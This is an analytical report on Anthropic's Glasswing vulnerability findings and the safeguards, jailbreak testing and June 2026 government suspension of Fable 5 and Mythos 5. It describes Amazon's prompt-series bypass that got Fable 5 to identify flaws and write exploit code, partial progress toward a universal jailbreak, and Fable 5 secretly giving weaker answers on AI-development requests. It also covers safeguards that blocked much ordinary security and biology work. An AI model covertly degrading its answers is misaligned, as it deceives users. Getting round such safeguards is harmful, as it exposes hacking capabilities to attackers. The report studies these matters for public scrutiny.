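
Anthropic said the scan was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which is 62.4% of the 6,202 it reported. People had confirmed only 1,094 of these. The rest of the estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked flaws would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones. Anthropic did not say how it chose which flaws to check first. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the rest would be confirmed. If that share were half the earlier rate, the total would still be about 2,500.

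The reviewers' figures also suggest that the model tended to overrate severity. The reviewers judged 493 of the flaws to be real but less serious than Mythos Preview had rated them. Maintainers later gave lower ratings too. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) reports that, among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These results do not contradict Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models did, since neither set of figures includes an earlier model for comparison.

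### Why maintainers had patched so few

Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches and suspected "something fishy" about the data. Anthropic had given three explanations in its update: many reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who had to write the patches were overloaded.

The first explanation was reasonable in May, but later figures show that the 90-day period can't be the main reason for the shortage. Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities by 22 May, and the 90 days had run out for all of them by 20 August. In early September, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 421 patches for everything it had ever reported. Even if all those patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, the known fixes would cover only about a quarter of those flaws. The true share could be higher,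 because maintainers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it. Some of the unpatched reports may also not have described real vulnerabilities, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without checking them, at the maintainers' request.

There is better evidence that maintainers were overloaded. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reported in June that companies' security teams and open-source projects were both struggling with the volume of reports. Stenberg described curl's key maintainers as strained and close to their limits. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, and now handles them in public so that more people can help.

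Organisations that fix their own code have moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. They did not have to persuade a volunteer to read a report and write a fix. But these flaws may have been easier to fix, so the difference in speed is hard to interpret.

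Some of the delay came before reports reached maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged on its dashboard that many confirmed bugs were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

### Two counts of the fixes

Anthropic publishes the open-source results in a dashboard of running totals and a ledger of individual findings. The ledger shows only a cryptographic hash for each finding until its details can be published safely. Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has reviewed the ledger several times and found that it does not match the dashboard.

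| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The November totals cover everything Claude models have found in open-source software since November 2025, not only what Mythos Preview found. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects.

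In September Garrity also found that Anthropic's separate lists of security advisories did not match the ledger. One list had 70 CVEs (numbered entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), while the ledger had 82. Garrity suspected that AI had helped produce the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

Garrity's next review was harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the overall total of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings "a staggering failure" and calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German AI website, compared the review with the dashboard and found that Garrity had copied the numbers correctly but had used the lower count of fixes. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released 208 patches between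 the two reviews, so fixing had not stalled.

It is unclear why the two counts differ so much. Anthropic's glossary defines the dashboard's term "patched upstream" but not the ledger's "fixed". Garrity's other research suggests that 217 is too low, because he traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by searching public records, and projects usually publish a CVE when they have a fix. Garrity was right that the records do not reconcile, and Anthropic could easily explain why.

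Garrity's reading of the duplicates is weaker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,670, which Garrity took as proof that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The duplicates instead show that Anthropic had been overcounting, and in November it lowered three of its totals partly for this reason. There is some evidence of delay on a smaller scale, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

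Garrity also doubted the share of findings that Anthropic describes as real, which rose from 90.8% to 94.2% even as duplicates and withdrawals grew. Anthropic counts a finding as real if an outside firm confirms the bug, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer does not plan to fix it, so the share can rise along with the number of duplicates. It covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and may not hold for the other 31,590.

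VulnCheck's remaining criticism was that the flaws had mattered little to attackers. The 442 CVEs made up about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two. The percentage leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. The small number of attacks could mean that the flaws were harmless, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

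Both reviewers have commercial interests. VulnCheck ended its reviews by advertising its products, as KIberblick pointed out. KIberblick runs its own AI search for open-source flaws and used the article to describe its results. It had checked 120 findings and reported them to 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. That is a much higher share than Anthropic's, although on a tiny scale.

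### Reports without human review

By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that avoids this backlog by sending reports from Anthropic's models directly to projects that join, without a person checking them first. Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

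Garrity objected that this moved the work of checking onto the maintainers Glasswing had promised to help. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the criticism and said Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication. One possible defence is that projects choose to join. Stenberg made a similar point about curl, which signed up in late October and received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email on 5 November.

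In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gave the maintainers' verdict on all 45 reports. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed change that would have created the vulnerability it described. The 11% vulnerability rate was below the average for reports curl had received in 2026, though curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic's system had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

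Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but far too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. They were also very long, and a person still had to work out the fix for most of the bugs. Eleven remained unaddressed nearly two weeks later. Stenberg was glad to have bugs reported, but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

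## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, the public one, has safeguards against misuse in several fields, and Claude Mythos 5 lifts some of them for approved users. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to sell a model of the same class as the one used in Glasswing to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It prepared the release while Glasswing's partners were still searching their own software, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

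Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that its public safeguards were too broad. At first, they blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so the company refined them after launch. The early launch most helped programmers whose work didn't involve security or biology, while the broad safeguards mostly hindered specialists in those fields.

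### What happens to a request

Fable 5's classifiers check what users ask and what the model writes. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers.

Suppose the online shop's programmer asks Fable 5 to add the missing check to the order page. Fable 5 should answer, because this is ordinary debugging. If the programmer then asks for a program that downloads every customer's orders, a classifier should stop Fable 5 from answering and pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The programmer sees a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 may still refuse, because it has its own safeguards.

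This fallback reduces the harm from the classifier's mistakes. A user with a harmless request still gets a useful answer, and an attacker gets no more help than a model already on sale would give. The fallback protects against attackers only while the fallback model is much less dangerous than Fable.

In July, Anthropic described how the classifiers should treat four categories of security request.

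| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
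| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The rule for finding flaws depended on what other models could do. If many public models could find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 would mainly hinder the people trying to fix it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find before it is found.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may only unlock something Anthropic was blocking out of caution. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so many of the blocks that users experienced as errors were intentional.

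Anthropic used the name Mythos 5 for versions with different safeguards. Glasswing partners could upgrade to a version without the security safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the security ones.

### A limit that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 give weaker answers, without telling users, when they asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the systems that train it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's explanation that Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

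Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called doing this without telling the user "shockingly hostile." Anthropic quickly changed the rule, and such requests now lead to an open refusal or a visible fallback. *Behold Mythos!* still objected that Anthropic was hindering people who might compete with it.

The competition objection applies whether or not users are notified, but secrecy added separate problems. A programmer who gets a poor answer may spend days looking for a mistake that a stronger model would have caught. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so a hidden restriction is harder to correct than a visible one.

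### Were the safeguards strong enough?

Anthropic's external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Outside organisations that Anthropic engaged to attack the safeguards had not found one for long agentic tasks either. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Anthropic later said that testing before launch totalled thousands of hours, including work by the US government and its own teams.

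Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, some of which used one of 30 published jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran hacking evaluations with the fallback switched off, and the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody tried to get around the safeguards in those evaluations, so they show only that the classifiers detect undisguised requests.

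In a harder internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could restart or go back whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Anthropic said it had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which leaves open whether the attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple ones.

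The institute's result deserves more weight than the bounty's. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, and a criminal group with money at stake could spend far longer. The institute made partial progress in a short time, and it was not selling the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported the bounty and the failed outside attacks but left out this progress.

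Anthropic thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The tests support this approach fairly well, but the approach depends on Anthropic noticing attacks in progress, which classifiers that judge one exchange at a time cannot do alone.

### How often the safeguards intervened

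Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers early use by all customers, most of whom were presumably not doing security work.

In an invented example, security professionals run 30 of 1,000 sessions. The classifiers intervene in 27 of those 30 and in 19 of the other 970.

| | Sessions | With a fallback | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 30 | 27 | 90% |
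| Everyone else | 970 | 19 | 2% |
| All users | 1,000 | 46 | 4.6% |

The average is below 5%, even though the model is nearly useless for security work. Professionals who give up on Fable 5 after a few blocks would lower the average further, because their sessions would no longer be counted. The measure also counts a fallback in a short chat the same as one at the decisive step of a task that has run for days.

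Anthropic's later statements suggest the real figures followed a similar pattern. The average was compatible with the safeguards blocking almost all biology questions at launch. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its public models blocked "most cyber work".

Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. The classifier it added after the US government's intervention in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. His company may benefit when customers use several models, but programmers have an obvious reason to prefer a tool that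 does not switch models halfway through a job.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards on. The underlying model is the same, so the safeguards probably account for much of the gap. The five-point loss is modest, and the test may contain more security work than most programmers do. Still, it is a loss on coding tasks, and the session averages Anthropic used to describe the safeguards' effect don't include it.

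### Thirty days of stored data

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic made it mandatory to store all requests and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms. Business customers with zero-retention agreements could previously avoid this. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

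The stored data lets Anthropic look for attacks spread over many requests, like the 2025 espionage campaign, and study the classifiers' mistakes. Storing the data also creates a new risk for customers, because a bank's requests, for example, may contain confidential code, and a government can demand data that a company holds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become "adjacent concepts".

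Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers and announced with version 5.1. The customer stores the data in cloud systems it controls, automated monitoring runs on the data there, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. This arrangement protects privacy better, but an organisation may have to investigate its own employees and decide what to report.

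Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, an exception that Anthropic extended to version 5.2 in November. The retention rule that Anthropic made compulsory in June therefore no longer applies to these customers, although its replacement isn't ready. The exception may be a reasonable risk, because large companies with contracts are less likely to be attackers than anonymous subscribers. However, someone using a stolen company account could take advantage of it to avoid detection.

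### Limits set by computing capacity

Anthropic also added Fable 5 to subscription plans in stages, for reasons unrelated to misuse. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so their heavy use takes up computing capacity without adding revenue.

| Period in 2026 | Fable in subscription plans |
|---|---|
| 9 to 22 June, as planned | Included at no extra cost |
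| From 23 June, as planned | Available only with paid usage credits, until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it |
| 1 to 7 July, after the suspension | Included for up to half of the weekly usage limit on most plans |
| After 7 July | Available with usage credits |
| November | Up to half of the weekly limit on Max and Ultra, shared with Mythos; usage credits on Pro |

Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". The schedule shows that the company thought subscribers would use more than it could supply at a fixed price, but not how many people wanted the model. The suspension interrupted the free period after three days. Capacity may not have been the only reason for the limit, since charging for credits also brings in revenue.

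Safety limits depend on what a user asks and whether Anthropic has approved that user, while capacity limits depend on how much the user uses and pays. An independent researcher on a Pro plan can therefore get approval to use Mythos for security work and still have to buy credits before sending a request.

The price of this class of model has fallen too. Fable 5, already much cheaper than Mythos Preview, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and version 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Lower operating costs, more capacity or stronger competition could each explain the cuts. The cuts make it less likely that any continuing shortage is severe, although the weekly limits suggest that Anthropic still has to ration use.

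### What changed in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards first. In August it rewrote the rules that guide the biology classifier and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

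Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September, with a similar change for security. Users could now use it to search source code for vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits. It still sent break-in tests and searches of compiled programs to Opus models. The new rule is easier to understand than the old one, which depended on whether other models could find the same flaw.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement using two different measures. In one place it reports 60% fewer false positives, and in another about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. Part of the reduction came from allowing a kind of request that Anthropic used to block, which would lower interventions even if the classifier were no better at telling attackers from defenders. The baseline was Fable 5's previous safeguards, which presumably included the classifier that had increased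 false alarms in July, so some of the gain may only reverse that increase.

Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the new safeguards, along with automated testing by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top band of its draft scale. Less serious jailbreaks could still exist.

Version 5.2 came out on 9 November and kept the division between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the usual fallback for security requests and Opus 5 for biology. Developers using the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

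Anthropic still sends security requests to Opus 4.8, probably because its newer Opus models are too capable. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. By November, Anthropic was selling the public two models, including Opus 5.5, with hacking skill around or above the level of a recent Mythos, and was relying on safeguards in both cases.

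### Ways to use Mythos

In June only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 directly, and Anthropic had no clear date for a wider programme. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the intermediate solution the company found in August. Business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, and partners began building it into their own security products.

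A Claude Security customer chooses a code repository and receives a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer never writes instructions for Mythos, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. A person must approve each patch. This is a stricter form of structured access than an API, because the developer controls the task as well as the model.

The list of vulnerabilities is still useful to an attacker, as the online shop example showed. Anthropic said the tool was for code that the customer owns, but did not explain how it checks ownership. Someone who stole a company's code would have to get a business account and risk leaving a trail, which is some deterrent. The restriction also makes the tool less useful to defenders whose work can't be done as a scan.

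Direct access to Mythos 5.1 began in September with a set of US organisations. People who want Mythos 5.2 can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program if they are biomedical researchers, or the Cyber Verification Program if they are security professionals. Approval by the Cyber Verification Program does not relax the biology safeguards.

### The Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program began as a free scheme with one level of access, giving approved users fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful model lines. On 6 October, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

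| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attack tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
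| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the intended work. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

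Red Team applicants must confirm stronger controls, including background checks and organisation-managed devices. They must also provide evidence that they do red-team work. A testing firm can use a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A small firm without either can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government. It considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, and operating such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the Specialized tier.

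The published criteria improve on Glasswing, whose first participants Anthropic chose without explaining how. A small company can see which requirements it doesn't meet, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Individuals can get Mythos through Defense Access, whereas individuals approved for OpenAI's Daybreak get fewer refusals only on less capable models. However, individuals cannot use Mythos to develop exploits, because that requires Red Team Access, which they cannot apply for.

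The user limits reduce one of the risks that the April leak exposed. At the leak rate assumed in the earlier example, one in 1,000 per person per year, an organisation with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance of a leak in a year. But across 200 such organisations, the chance of at least one leak would still be above 99%. Weekly key changes and checks on devices matter more at that scale, because they shorten a leak or make it less likely.

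Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research, but not work for clients. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate permission for each service, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would give clients this access. Data retention is compulsory by default, but some organisations with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos are exempt.

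Anthropic attributes the delay in Red Team reviews to the number of applications. The delay is the clearest public sign of demand for the programme, but it could also reflect a small review team, since Anthropic has not published the number of applications or the share it approves. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Anthropic warns that even after approval, the classifiers may block some of the work that a tier allows.

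## The US government's intervention in the releases of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases, two weeks apart. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch because of an order from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Until then developers had made such decisions themselves, although the White House had objected when Anthropic wanted to add partners to Project Glasswing.

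| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group |
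| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| Early August | The administration finishes its review framework but does not publish it |

### The voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which was already using Mythos Preview, decides which models qualify, after classified tests and consultation with other officials.

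A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days and works with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get it early. The government's access comes before the partners' access, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. Under one clause, the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

The agencies had 60 days to design the review, so it did not exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but there was no agreed standard for passing.

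### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

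Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. New controls usually go through a period of public comment, but Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explained in June. Just Security, another legal publication, noted that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter could cover people inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as sending it to that person's home country.

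Commerce cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia.

It is doubtful whether these powers cover the use of a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has handed over the technology. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train rival models on the answers, but it has previously said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three Commerce opinions from 2009 to 2014 treated remote use of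 cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. The rule on military intelligence was an odd basis for an order covering all foreign nationals, though Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking skill gave the concern about military intelligence some factual support.

The order also showed customers abroad that a developer's government, like the developer, can in effect cut off a hosted model. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Politicians in France called for AI systems that no foreign government could switch off.

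### What Amazon found

The order followed a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sold access to Anthropic's models. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which its safeguards should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request.

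Officials feared that attackers could get past the safeguards and use the underlying model's full capabilities. One official said in an Axios report on the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Politico reported that Amodei and senior officials spoke several times before the order and that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow.

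Semafor reported a more alarming reason for the order, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Solid evidence of such use would have justified an overnight order much better than Amazon's report did, but none is public.

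Anthropic considered the finding minor. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had turned up only a few simple, previously known ones. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

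Many outside specialists agreed with Anthropic. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and described the prompts as support for defensive work. She argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The online shop's programmer, for example, would make much the same request as Amazon's researchers did.

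According to SC Media, the open letter called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. However, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective at this than any other model, and Mythos Preview had a large lead over other models in exploit tests. The signatories didn't need to claim otherwise, because they had a stronger argument that the bypass allowed only a secure review of code and so had not unlocked the dangerous abilities at all.

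Anthropic's comparison supports that argument for the examples in Amazon's report, but it does not show what the technique would have produced on harder code, where a stronger model has more of an advantage. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no results from harder code. Its later conduct at least fits the claim, since in September it let ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is broadly what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

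### How the models returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington the weekend after the order. On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about anonymous users. International Glasswing partners were still waiting for access when Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

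By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both sets extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the department's own specialists gave little support to the idea that the original safeguards were too weak for public use.

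The draft severity scale that Anthropic began with Amazon and other partners scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain the technique

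If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on discoverability, since asking a model to fix code takes no special knowledge. Anthropic's first outline included no method for combining the four scores, so two assessors could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

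Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity, and to have staff watch for reports around the clock. It also invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards before broadly releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic staff would work beside the government's testers. The company would also notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with the government before publishing them, and provide computing capacity for government tests. These promises did not commit Anthropic to wait for the government's approval.

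### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners instead, a change Sam Altman called "bad news" when he announced it. Axios described these first users as approved by the government, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI's announcement did not name the partners or explain who made the final decision on their access.

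The request affected a model that had no public users yet, so unlike the order against Anthropic, it did not interrupt anyone's work. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as much output. Earlier in June, an administration official had told Axios that any future model beyond the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release.

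The limit also covered Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, so holding Terra back probably did little for security. OpenAI did not say whether officials had asked it to limit the cheaper models too or whether it preferred to launch all three together.

OpenAI objected to making such requests the norm because they kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. CAISI then ran more tests, while technical experts from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after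 the preview began.

A White House official disputed that the administration had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This was correct under the executive order, but it was a less convincing account of OpenAI's position, since the company had just seen a competitor lose access to its own customers after refusing a similar request.

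### How well the review worked

In June, outsiders could not tell what standard a model had to meet to stay on sale. Officials gave at least three: whether Anthropic had fixed a particular bypass, whether the model exceeded the Mythos level, and whether the government had strengthened its own defences. A developer can fix a bypass by improving its safeguards, but it can do little except wait while the government strengthens its defences. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order against Anthropic arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals as "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

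The framework that followed in August made the process more regular but not much clearer to outsiders. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the tests and the threshold are classified, and that the government shares them with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". People briefed on the framework told Axios in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

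The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall these models after a mistake. If the administration judged that the most dangerous models were all closed, a rule based on capability alone would have covered the same models, and would also cover any open-weight model that caught up.

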